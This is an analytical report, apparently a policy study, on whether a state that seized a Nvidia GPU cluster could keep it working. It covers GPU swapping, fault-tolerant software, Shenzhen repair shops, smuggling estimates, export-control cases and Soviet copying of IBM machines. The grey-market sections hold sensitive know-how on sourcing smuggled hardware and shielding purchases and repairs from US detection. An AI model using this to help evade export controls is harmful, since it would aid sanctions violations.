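Swapping only whole eight-GPU boards would work little better than swapping nothing. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, 12 percent of servers would be complete after three years, compared with 9 percent without swapping. The host state should therefore train a few technicians to replace single GPU modules, and let them practice on failed boards.

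Some parts can't be separated. If a GPU's memory fails, its processor can't be used to repair another GPU, and the NVLink switch chips are fixed to the eight-GPU board. Nvidia's Fabric Manager can turn off a failed switch chip and continue at five sixths of the NVLink speed, but Nvidia says this works only on A100 systems. In a newer server, a dead switch chip would probably stop all CUDA programs until someone replaced the board. The old board's eight GPUs could then be moved to other servers.

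Firmware should cause less trouble, unless the host state updated only half the cluster, which would split the pool of parts in two.

The 72-GPU racks are at a disadvantage because the standard replacement is a tray of four GPUs. But a rack doesn't need every tray. Beam's developers trained on 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, or 64 GPUs, and kept the other two trays running as spares. If the reference cluster worked the same way and its staff moved trays between racks, its spare trays would last about a year at the 3 percent rate and four months at 9 percent.

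The staff also don't have to discard a tray with one dead GPU. Nvidia's rack software can mark a group of GPUs as degraded and set some of them aside while the rest keep communicating at full speed. It would make sense to put the trays with three working GPUs in the same racks and use those racks for smaller jobs.

### Damage and old age

Technicians will sometimes break a GPU while moving it. If they ruin one in every 20 they move, including replacements, each natural failure uses up 1/(1 − 0.05) GPUs, or about 1.05. An annual loss rate of 9 percent then becomes 9.5 percent, and after five years 62 percent of the servers are complete instead of 64 percent. If they ruined one in five, 57 percent would be complete. The breakage rate would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of swapping, unless one mistake often destroyed a whole board.

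Aging could do more harm. Engineers often describe it with the Weibull model, in which the chance that a part still works after t years is exp(−(t/τ)^k). Here τ is the time by which 63 percent of the parts have failed. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and rises with age if k is larger.

The Titan supercomputer gives a rough idea of k. If about 95 percent of the GPUs in its warmest bottom-cage positions lasted three years and 60 percent lasted six, k was about 3.3. The 95 percent figure covers the whole cage, so the share for the warmest positions could be lower. If the curve continued, 27 percent would still work after eight years, while a constant failure rate would leave about half. A host state might see few failures for three or four years, conclude that its cluster was sturdy, and then lose GPUs much faster than it had planned. Cannibalization can't prevent this, because the GPUs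 in a dismantled server are as old as the ones they replace.

### Servers with seven GPUs

A server with seven working GPUs can still be used, though the model counts it as incomplete. NVIDIA says that on a server without virtual machines, Fabric Manager ignores a failed GPU and connects the others over NVLink. An administrator can also tell the driver to ignore a GPU that keeps failing. The driver identifies the GPU by serial number, not slot, so a replacement in the same slot works normally.

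When an eight-GPU server loses one GPU, standard programs for running large models can use only four of the remaining seven. A large model is usually divided evenly among a server's GPUs, and attention, one of its main operations, is made up of a fixed number of equal pieces called heads. If eight groups of heads are split among seven GPUs, one GPU gets two groups and the others wait for it. The programs therefore use only one, two, four or eight GPUs.

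Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this in *FailSafe*. Each of the seven GPUs takes one group of heads. All seven keep a copy of the eighth group and use it for different users' requests, so the extra work is shared evenly. The storage of the model's working memory also rotates among the GPUs so that none fills up before the others. The researchers tested the system on a server with eight H100s, using it to imitate a cluster of eight such servers in which GPUs failed and came back. Llama 3.1 70B, which needs at least three GPUs, reached 95 percent of the surviving GPUs' ideal throughput. Mixtral 8x22B, which needs at least five, reached 92 percent. Throughput was 1.28 times that of standard software for Llama and 1.71 times for Mixtral.

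On the reference cluster, this kind of software would save the staff a lot of work moving GPUs. The next table shows the share of the original GPUs in use at a 9 percent failure rate when nobody moves a GPU. It assumes that the staff keep the other parts working, and it does not subtract the 5 to 8 percent of throughput that Xu and colleagues' system loses.

| What the software can use | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
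|---|---|---|---|
| Only all eight GPUs | 49% | 12% | 3% |
| Eight or four | 74% | 55% | 45% |
| Any number from five to eight | 91% | 72% | 50% |
| For comparison, perfect swapping | 91% | 76% | 64% |

Flexible software works nearly as well as perfect swapping for about three years. By the fifth year, many servers have four or fewer working GPUs, and swapping becomes worthwhile again for models that need five. A model that fits on three GPUs, such as Llama 3.1 70B, could still use 63 percent of the cluster's GPUs, nearly all those still working. The host state would need programmers to add these methods to its existing software, because Xu and colleagues built theirs into a small separate program. A simpler choice is to run only models small enough to fit on one GPU, so that a dead GPU doesn't take any working ones out of use.

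### Very large models

The largest models must be spread across many servers, so one failed chip can stop dozens of others. Li and colleagues at Huawei designed ReviveMoE for this situation. They assumed that the failed chip might never return, as would be true for the host state. They ran DeepSeek V3 on 80 Huawei AI chips and simulated the loss of one. The system was running again on the remaining 79 after 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. In the worst case, when another chip had to load the lost part of the model from disk, recovery was still 36.6 percent faster than a restart.

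DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. It can therefore run with some experts missing. When Li and colleagues removed one expert in 32, the model's average score on ten tests fell only from 0.683 to about 0.68. When they removed the quarter of the experts it used most on a set of school math problems, its score on those problems fell from 0.641 to 0.318. A host state could accept one or two missing experts for a few hours, but should then reload them onto another chip.

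The speed of recovery hardly affects how much of the cluster works. If 2,880 GPUs died in a year and each recovery was 73 seconds faster, the total saving would be about 58 hours of one 80-chip group's time. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports stalls 160 to 213 times shorter than with other software, but this would also have little effect on how much of the cluster works. Users would notice the shorter stalls, while the host state would benefit mainly by being able to keep fewer GPUs in reserve.

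ReviveMoE handles the loss of one chip at a time, but not of several servers at once. It also relies on Huawei's own software for communication between chips, so the staff of an Nvidia cluster could not use the program itself, though they could copy the idea.

### Training on damaged racks

Training suffers more from scattered failures. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) calculated that a 32,000-GPU cluster training in tightly connected groups of 64 can use only 94 percent of its GPUs when 0.1 percent have failed, because each failed GPU disables the other 63 in its group. By the same arithmetic, a cluster that lost 3 percent of its GPUs in a year, without moving any GPUs between groups, would have about 15 percent of its groups intact.

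One proposed method lets a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs and a smaller share of the training data. The groups still have to combine their results, which is difficult because a group of 62 GPUs divides the model differently from a group of 64. The method therefore rearranges the results before and after each exchange, mostly while the GPUs are busy with other calculations. In a simulation of 32,000 Blackwell GPUs, this reduced the loss of throughput from as much as 12 percent to 3 percent. When the job had to process the same amount of data at each step, it needed 16 spare 32-GPU groups instead of 90.

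The evidence for training is thinner than for inference. Arfeen and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, tested a prototype on only two machines and simulated the rest. They also assumed repairs within days, so no more than about 0.4 percent of the GPUs were dead at any time. A seized cluster would pass that level within weeks or months. Its staff could keep the racks used for training closer to that level by moving failed parts into a few other racks.

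A version of the method that lost less than 1 percent gave extra power to the surviving GPUs in a damaged group so they could keep up. This required a new rack design, and the higher power might wear out GPUs that the host state couldn't replace.

As the stock shrinks, the staff could reserve the complete servers for training and use the damaged ones for inference. Even at 9 percent, perfect swapping would leave about 24,000 GPUs in complete servers after three years, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The shortage would affect which projects the staff chose long before it ended large training jobs.

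Unreliable GPUs could also be moved to inference instead of being scrapped. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few GPUs caused most of the errors on the Delta supercomputer. In a recalculation from past records that excluded the worst GPUs, the average time between errors on a server rose from 67 to 190 hours. This suggests that removing a few bad GPUs would make training much smoother. One GPU on Delta produced memory errors for 17 days because nobody was watching for them and resetting it.

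The staff should try a restart before they write off any part. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware, with no reset or repair, resolved 22.7 percent of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. It also cites a 256-GPU study in which the share was 73 percent.

### Lower power and cooler halls

How much longer GPUs would last at lower power is unknown. The cost in speed is better known, and it depends on the work.

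When a model generates its answer, the GPU mostly waits for its memory, so slowing the processor has little effect on speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that fixing the processor at a lower clock speed saved up to 32 percent of the energy for this stage and reduced throughput by less than 1 percent. Limiting total power had almost no effect because the GPUs were already drawing less than the limit. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, reports an older, less favorable result, in which a power limit saved 22 to 24 percent of the energy when running LLaMA-65B but made it 5 to 8 percent slower.

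Setting the power limit too low makes GPUs much slower. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Blackwell GPUs at limits from 300 to 600 watts. With a single request, speed was the same from 600 down to 400 watts, but at 300 watts it fell by a factor of 3.1. These cards use far less power than the GPUs in a GB300 rack, so the host state would have to find the threshold for its own machines, which it could do in an afternoon on one server.

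Heavy calculation, which is closer to training, loses more speed when power is limited. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports a matrix multiplication test in which the H100 and H200 gained a lot of speed as the power limit rose from 200 to 400 watts. Between 500 and 700 watts, each step up added only about 10 percent more speed.

In the model, whether lower power pays off depends on how much it slows the GPUs. Suppose it cut the failure rate from 9 to 6 percent, which is a guess. If it made the GPUs 7 percent slower, the cluster would have less capacity than at full power for almost two and a half years, and would need about five years to complete more total work. If it made them only 1 percent slower, capacity would be higher after about four months. A host state that mainly ran finished models should therefore lower the clock speed at once, but one that wanted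 to train a large model quickly would have good reason to wait.

The evidence for cooling is better. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) reports that the share of Titan's GPUs that failed varied with cabinet location and was similar in neighboring cabinets. This fits the earlier finding that heat in the room was partly to blame. The staff could use this pattern with little extra work, because cannibalization already requires them to choose which servers to dismantle. If two servers have the same number of dead GPUs, the staff should dismantle the one in the hotter spot and leave its place empty.

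## Could repairs and parts come from the grey market?

The host state could probably get repairs on the grey market, but replacement GPUs would be expensive and the supply unreliable. The grey market is trade in parts and repairs outside the vendor's authorized channels, including trade that breaks export controls. Small Chinese companies already repair Nvidia GPUs that US law forbids Nvidia to service, usually for a few thousand dollars each. The reference cluster would need only about 1 percent as many replacement GPUs as smugglers brought into China in 2025. But by late 2026 an eight-GPU server cost about $3 million in China, and American officials would know which site the parts were for.

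### Repair shops in Shenzhen

China is the closest real case of many Nvidia GPUs running without the vendor's help. The US banned sales of the A100 and H100 there in September 2022, and Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in the country. In July 2025 about a dozen small companies were doing this work instead, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, carried by BNN Bloomberg. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China, but Reuters' sources asked for anonymity.

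One Shenzhen company says it repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers and is set up like a customer's data center. Another Shenzhen company, which used to rent out GPUs, says it can repair up to 200 a month.

The first company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The second charges about 10 percent of the original selling price, or $2,500 for an H100 that cost $25,000 new. Black-market sites in China were then selling H100s for $45,000 to $53,000, according to Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. A repair therefore cost roughly 3 to 6 percent of the black-market price.

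At the high failure rate of 9 percent a year, the reference cluster would lose about 240 GPUs a month, which is half of what the larger company can handle. At 3 percent, it would lose 80 a month.

The workload could be heavier than that. Reuters' sources said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. For 32,000 GPUs, that would mean 530 to 1,330 repairs a month, and the upper figure is nearly twice the two companies' combined capacity. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for a new cluster, because a repair shop's count includes minor faults that don't disable a GPU, and some of the GPUs in China had been running around the clock for years. The sources also came from an industry that earns money from repairs.

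### What a workshop can fix

The shops test software, repair fans, diagnose and repair faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Reuters didn't explain how the shops repair the memory. The table is a judgment based on how the hardware is built.

| Fault | Can a workshop fix it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Server fan or power supply | Yes | Ordinary parts |
| Power circuits on the GPU module | Often | Small electronic parts, or the board of another dead module |
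| A few bad rows of memory | Sometimes | Diagnostic software |
| Dead HBM stack | No | Another working GPU package |
| Dead GPU chip | No | Another working GPU package |

The last two rows show the limits of repair. No workshop can make an Nvidia GPU chip or realistically replace a single memory stack. A very skilled shop might move a complete working package from a module with a ruined board to one with a good board. This would be like swapping parts on site, but with a smaller component. Nobody seems to have published how often such transfers work with data-center GPUs.

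The repair shops' success rate would matter a great deal, but no shop has published its rate. The next table shows the effect of different success rates when 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, assuming that staff can move individual GPUs between servers and that repaired GPUs last as long as the others.

| Share of dead GPUs that the workshop revives | GPUs lost for good in the first year | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years |
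|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,880 | 76% | 64% |
| A quarter | 2,160 | 82% | 71% |
| Half | 1,440 | 87% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 720 | 93% | 89% |

Even a mediocre workshop would be worth having. If each repair of a Blackwell GPU cost 10 percent of the GPU's American price, or about $7,000, trying to repair all 2,880 would cost about $20 million a year, far less than buying new ones.

### Nvidia's warnings

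Nvidia disputes that any of this is practical. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." In April 2026 the company called diverting large systems "a recipe for failure" and said it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Nvidia has a reason to discourage buyers and also has to convince Washington that its controls work.

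Black-market prices in China suggest that buyers expect AI servers to usually keep working without Nvidia's help. In June 2026 servers with A100 GPUs, a model then more than five years old, had tripled in price and sold for up to $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has used smuggled Blackwell GPUs to develop a model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), though that report relied on unnamed sources.

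Chinese lenders have also accepted the hardware as collateral. A Shanghai company borrowed 96 million yuan against equipment that included a GB300 NVL72 rack, the type approved for the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The bank presumably expected the rack to hold its value for a while. But none of these buyers or lenders has published how many of the GPUs still work, so the technical half of Nvidia's claim remains largely untested.

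Nvidia's warning is more plausible for the 72-GPU racks than for older servers. There seem to be no public reports of Chinese shops repairing Blackwell GPUs. Such repairs may come later, because smuggled Blackwells began to arrive in large numbers in 2025 and many would not need repair until 2027 or later. But Blackwells will probably be harder to fix than H100s. Each package contains two GPU chips and eight memory stacks, so it has more parts that can't be replaced. A host state that seized a Blackwell cluster might have to help repairers learn by letting them practise on its own dead GPUs.

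### How many GPUs smugglers move

The host state would have to replace any GPU that was beyond repair, and smugglers have moved far more GPUs than it would need. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first method starts with about 157,000 diverted or missing chips in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected. This method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses.

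Newer chips count as more than one H100, so the number of actual chips is smaller, about 280,000 for 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. At the high failure rate, the reference cluster would lose 2,880 GPUs in its first year, which is about 1 percent of that estimate and under 3 percent of Epoch AI's lowest plausible figure. Trade statistics also point to smuggling on this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

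The supply may now be shrinking. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A Chinese trader predicted that supplies would run out within two or three months, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. If the supply fell by 90 percent, the reference cluster would need about a tenth of what was left in the high case, and it would be competing with Chinese AI companies for those servers.

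### What replacements would cost

Grey-market prices have risen quickly. An eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026, after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. By June it cost more than 8 million, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. By the end of November it cost about 22 million, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). The same server cost about $550,000 in the United States in April, though later listings were higher.

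The table shows what the host state would pay each year to replace every GPU that died, if it bought whole servers and could not repair any.

| Price per server | 120 servers a year (3% of GPUs fail) | 360 servers a year (9% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| $550,000, United States, April 2026 | $66 million | $198 million |
| $1 million, China, April 2026 | $120 million | $360 million |
| $3 million, China, late November 2026 | $360 million | $1.08 billion |

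All 4,000 servers would have cost about $2.2 billion at the American price. At the highest Chinese price, keeping the cluster at full size in the high case would cost the host state nearly half that amount every year. A rich Gulf government could afford this for a while, but might do better to let the cluster shrink and buy only the parts it needed most.

The $3 million figure is uncertain because it comes from only three resellers, and people in the trade told reporters that many online sellers may be middlemen or scammers. B300 servers had long been out of stock at one Shenzhen reseller, which could offer only older GPUs. Some buyers waited several weeks or longer for delivery. The host state would have to test each purchase carefully, because it couldn't return a dead server to Nvidia.

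Used B300 servers have become more plentiful outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 made it harder for foreign data centers to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and some operators in Southeast Asia have been selling machines they no longer need. Thousands of B300s have reportedly come up for resale (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A host state might therefore pay less than a buyer in Shenzhen, but the surplus may not last, and the same rule restricts who can legally buy these machines.

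The staff would have fewer places to look for parts if the cluster used 72-GPU racks. The GPUs in these racks are mounted on tray boards that a B300 server doesn't have, so the staff probably couldn't use modules from one in the other. At least one GB300 system, the rack in Shanghai, reached China, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. But one rack is weak evidence that spare trays are on sale.

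### Prosecutions and blacklists

The November rule requires a US license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a license for the UAE, except in deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The company that took over a seized cluster would presumably lose any preapproval it had.

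American prosecutors have also made the trade riskier. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions. The table covers the two largest recent criminal cases and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

| Case | Alleged scale | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought by a Southeast Asian company, at least $510 million diverted to China within weeks | One man has pleaded guilty, one awaits trial and one is a fugitive |
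| California company owner | More than $300 million | Arrested |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | Under criminal investigation and on a US trade blacklist |

In the first case, Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer," pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes the alleged diversions and the status of the other two men, who are presumed innocent. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the California case.

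Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI cites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put it and six related firms on the Entity List, so suppliers need a license to send them US-regulated technology, and Washington will probably refuse to grant one (Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*).

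A host state's cluster operator could expect the same treatment. Beyond GPUs, the listing would require a license for American-made power supplies, memory modules and test equipment that ordinary trade rules might otherwise let through. Chinese manufacturers could supply many of these parts, as well as optical transceivers. The listing would mainly make it harder to get parts with few makers outside America and its allies.

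Chip-location checks would add another risk for sellers. By July 2025 American lawmakers from both parties had introduced bills to require them, and the Trump administration supported the idea, according to Reuters. With the checks in place, officials would notice sooner if a GPU in another country disappeared, and its last legal owner would have to explain. Sellers would then charge more or stop selling.

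### Sales to Russia and Iran

At least one route to Russia appears to run through China. According to Stan, a Shenzhen vendor told a newspaper in November 2026 that he sells to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese customers. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million per server.

This is one seller's claim about his own business, with no quantities, so it can't show how much hardware either country gets. But it suggests that some Chinese traders would sell to a customer under American sanctions. Russia is a useful comparison for a host state because most of its Western technology suppliers had withdrawn. However, unlike a seized cluster, which is at one address, Russian buyers can be spread across many companies and sites.

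### What China could offer and might want

The Chinese government could help a host state much more than a few traders could. It could let repair companies send technicians, encourage manufacturers to sell parts, and provide engineers who have kept Nvidia clusters running without Nvidia's help. China would lose little by doing this, but it would find Nvidia GPUs harder to spare, because Chinese AI companies are already paying several times the American price for them.

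China could also offer its own AI chips. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, has opened a 1-gigawatt data center whose clusters each contain 10,000 chips from Chinese makers, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). These chips would not fit in Nvidia servers or run CUDA programs directly, so they could replace part of the cluster but not repair it. In the long run they might still be China's most valuable offer, since supplying them wouldn't depend on smuggling.

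China would most likely ask for computing time in return, though this is a guess. The November rule requires a license for any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 1 percent of the reference cluster. The rule also covers chips that are already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A legitimate operator would have strong reasons to obey the rule, but a host state that Washington had already cut off would have much less to lose by breaking it.

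An American B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to a price tracker that Freedom Bunker cites. At that price, a tenth of the reference cluster would earn about $200 million a year if it ran constantly. That would buy 360 new servers at the American price, but only about 67 at the Shenzhen price.

Beijing would also have reasons to refuse. Washington has allowed several Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. Tencent and ByteDance received their first 10,000 apiece in August 2026, for use only in Hong Kong. If China openly supported a seized cluster, the US could cancel these sales and blacklist the Chinese companies involved. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. Beijing might prefer to let small repair firms do the work without officially acknowledging it.

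### One customer with a known address

Smuggling into China succeeds partly because it has many sellers and hidden buyers, so when investigators close one channel, the others continue. A seized cluster would be a single customer, and American officials could estimate which parts it needed from the type and number of its GPUs. They could warn every large reseller of B300 equipment and question any unusual order in the region. A supplier that sold to the cluster regularly would be easier to find than one that sold a few servers to each of a hundred companies.

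On the other hand, the host state would control its own ports and customs, so nobody would have to hide the equipment after it arrived. The state would also need few servers, less than one a day even in the high case of 360 a year, and buying several years' stock in advance would mean fewer deals to protect. Large Chinese companies often avoid owning smuggled hardware because they fear sanctions, but that threat would not deter a government already under sanctions.

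Repairs would be easier to protect than purchases if the technicians came to the cluster. Dead GPUs sent to Shenzhen could be seized at each border, and the repairers might be tempted to keep them, because a working B300 was worth about $375,000 in China in late 2026 and the repair fee would be perhaps $7,000. A local workshop would need soldering equipment, test servers and perhaps a few dozen people, who could train local technicians to take over.

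## Did copying Western computers let the Soviet bloc support them?

The Soviet bloc built its own versions of Western computers, which let it run Western software without the vendors and make spare parts at home. It still lacked reliable hardware, good disk drives and an effective repair service. A host state could not make spare GPUs by copying, because a current GPU is far harder to imitate than a 1970s computer. The bloc's trouble with repairs is therefore more relevant to a seized cluster than its ability to make parts.

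### The IBM-compatible family

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger model without rewriting any software. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970 (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*).

Soviet users wrote most of their own software and repaired their own machines, often changing them so much that two owners of the same model couldn't share a program. The first Soviet attempt at a family of compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them.

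In December 1969 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to develop a family of computers together, according to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*. They named it the Unified System (ES in Russian), but most people called it Ryad, meaning "row" or "series". National pride was an argument for designing it from scratch, but East Germany wanted to follow IBM, as it was already doing on its own. IBM's huge stock of software helped decide the question in favor of following IBM.

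Serial production began in 1972. The table combines details from Goodman and from the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

| Country | Main computers in the first series | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | ES-1020, ES-1030, ES-1050 | Built about 80 percent of the total |
| East Germany | ES-1040 | About 100 a year by the end of 1975 |
| Bulgaria | ES-1020, to the Soviet design | Also made disk drives |
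| Hungary | ES-1010, under a French license | Could not run IBM software |
| Czechoslovakia | ES-1021, a modified Czech design | Only partly compatible |
| Poland | One ES-1030 prototype by 1975 | Also made printers |

The partners built about 1,700 computers from 1971 to 1975. A senior Soviet planner had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000. The CIA based its count on plant visits, emigrants' accounts and published sources, and was less sure of the 1975 figures than of the earlier ones.

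A second series, compatible with IBM's System/370, followed in the late 1970s. The first machines in each series reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM originals did, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The CIA estimated that ordinary users were about four years further behind because the copies were scarcer, less reliable and poorer value.

The bloc also copied minicomputers, the smaller machines that ran laboratories and production lines. The SM-3 and SM-4 imitated the PDP-11 from the American company DEC and ran DEC's software unchanged. They came four to six years after the originals. The SM-1 and SM-2 imitated a Hewlett-Packard design but couldn't run Hewlett-Packard's software, so their users missed the main benefit of copying. Production was small. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM computers a year by 1982, while DEC had nearly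 100,000 PDP-11s installed by the end of 1981. In 1985 the CIA expected the Soviets to have a machine by the end of that year that could run software for the VAX, DEC's more powerful line from 1978.

### Software and spare parts

By Goodman's account, IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years on software for System/360. The Soviet bloc could get this software fairly easily, because several bloc countries had legally bought small IBM machines, which came with software and the right to join SHARE, IBM's main user group.

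Making the software run was harder. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The commands stayed in English, so some Soviet operators worked with a dictionary. But by 1984 the bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

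The Soviet bloc's Ryad computers used the same instructions as IBM's computers and the same kinds of connection to other equipment, but had different circuits inside. Goodman and Davis (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. A year later Goodman described it more narrowly as a functional duplication. Owners could swap a processor or another large unit between a Ryad and an IBM computer with little difficulty, but not a small component. A Soviet factory could make replacement boards for a Ryad, but they would not have repaired an IBM computer.

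The chips were simple enough for the bloc to imitate. The smaller Ryads used chips with at most ten logic gates each (circuits that perform one elementary yes-or-no operation). The ES-1020 needed only eight types of chip, according to *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* by Przhijalkovskiy, a veteran of the project. Soviet engineers modeled the chips on a Texas Instruments series and kept the same pin arrangement. At first they copied the circuit diagrams exactly. When that caused production problems, they added a transistor to some of the circuits, and the altered chips ran at about the original speed.

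Even so, the bloc needed Western help to make its parts. A French company helped build a $55 million factory in Minsk that produced a million eight-layer circuit boards a year. The Soviet Union also bought or smuggled machinery for most steps of chipmaking. A complete embargo on factory equipment would have left the bloc with fewer spare parts, and probably worse ones.

### Breakdowns, disks and repairs

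Many Soviet computers were unreliable because of bad parts. Przhijalkovskiy blames the chemical industry, which failed to provide a steady supply of the plastic that sealed the chips. The larger ES-1050 used faster chips that ran very hot, and for long periods after installation some of these machines barely worked.

East Germany did much better. An American manufacturer examined its ES-1040, the most successful copy, and found it highly reliable. Copying IBM's design had taken scientists and engineers at least 7,000 person-years. The East Germans also had some of the best access to Western technology, and they combined bloc components with American, West German and Japanese ones.

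Peripherals, the equipment that stores data or moves it in and out of a computer, were the weakest part of the system. Most early Ryads used Bulgarian disk drives that held 7.25 megabytes or imported ones that held 30. Bulgaria bought many of the recording heads for its drives from the West. In 1985 the CIA still estimated that Soviet disk technology was about ten years behind American technology. Typical machines also had only about a quarter of the planned main memory, so many IBM programs were too big to run on them without changes.

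Repairs were slow, partly because factories had little reason to support their customers. A Soviet factory's main target was usually the number of processors it made, and the planners assigned its customers to it. Goodman reports that a part an American customer would have received within hours or days could take a year to arrive. He also quotes a Soviet account of an institute in Uzbekistan that kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer overheated, and the institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. The CIA reported that the Soviets needed two and a half to three times as many people to run a computer as Western operators did.

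Przhijalkovskiy gives a more favorable account. The Soviet Union set up regional service centers during the 1970s, and he counts central maintenance, training and warranty repair among the reasons the ES computers became popular. But he was defending his own project, and the CIA still described customer support as "very poor" in 1985. Still, the stories from Uzbekistan and similar places may be worse than average. Goodman notes that the military and the KGB did not accept poor service, though outsiders knew little about how well their computers ran.

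### Was copying a mistake?

Critics argue that the Soviet Union lost its own tradition of computer design by imitating IBM. *RYAD*, a post on an internet forum, calls the decision "a tremendous blow to Soviet computer designers and engineers", who had to catch up with IBM using components that were years behind. A forum post is weak evidence for how the designers felt, but the decision was disputed. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, a history of the field, describes the political intrigue and personal struggles around the ES project.

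As the critics say, the Soviet bloc's computers lagged behind Western ones. The CIA put the bloc about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. In 1980 it expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would still be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Because the bloc had adopted IBM's design, it had to keep up with IBM's changes or lose access to new IBM software.

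Przhijalkovskiy replies that compatibility was a sensible commercial choice. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, and about 85 percent of general-purpose computers in the West used the System/370 design. Sales seem to support him. The BESM-6, a Soviet design that was among the world's best when it appeared, couldn't run most other computers' software and sold 454 units from 1967 to 1983. The ES-1061, a later Ryad model, sold 566 between 1983 and 1988.

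Soviet designers also kept working on other machines. Ryads made up only about 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. The Elbrus, a large scientific computer, continued as a separate project, though it borrowed ideas from the American company Burroughs.

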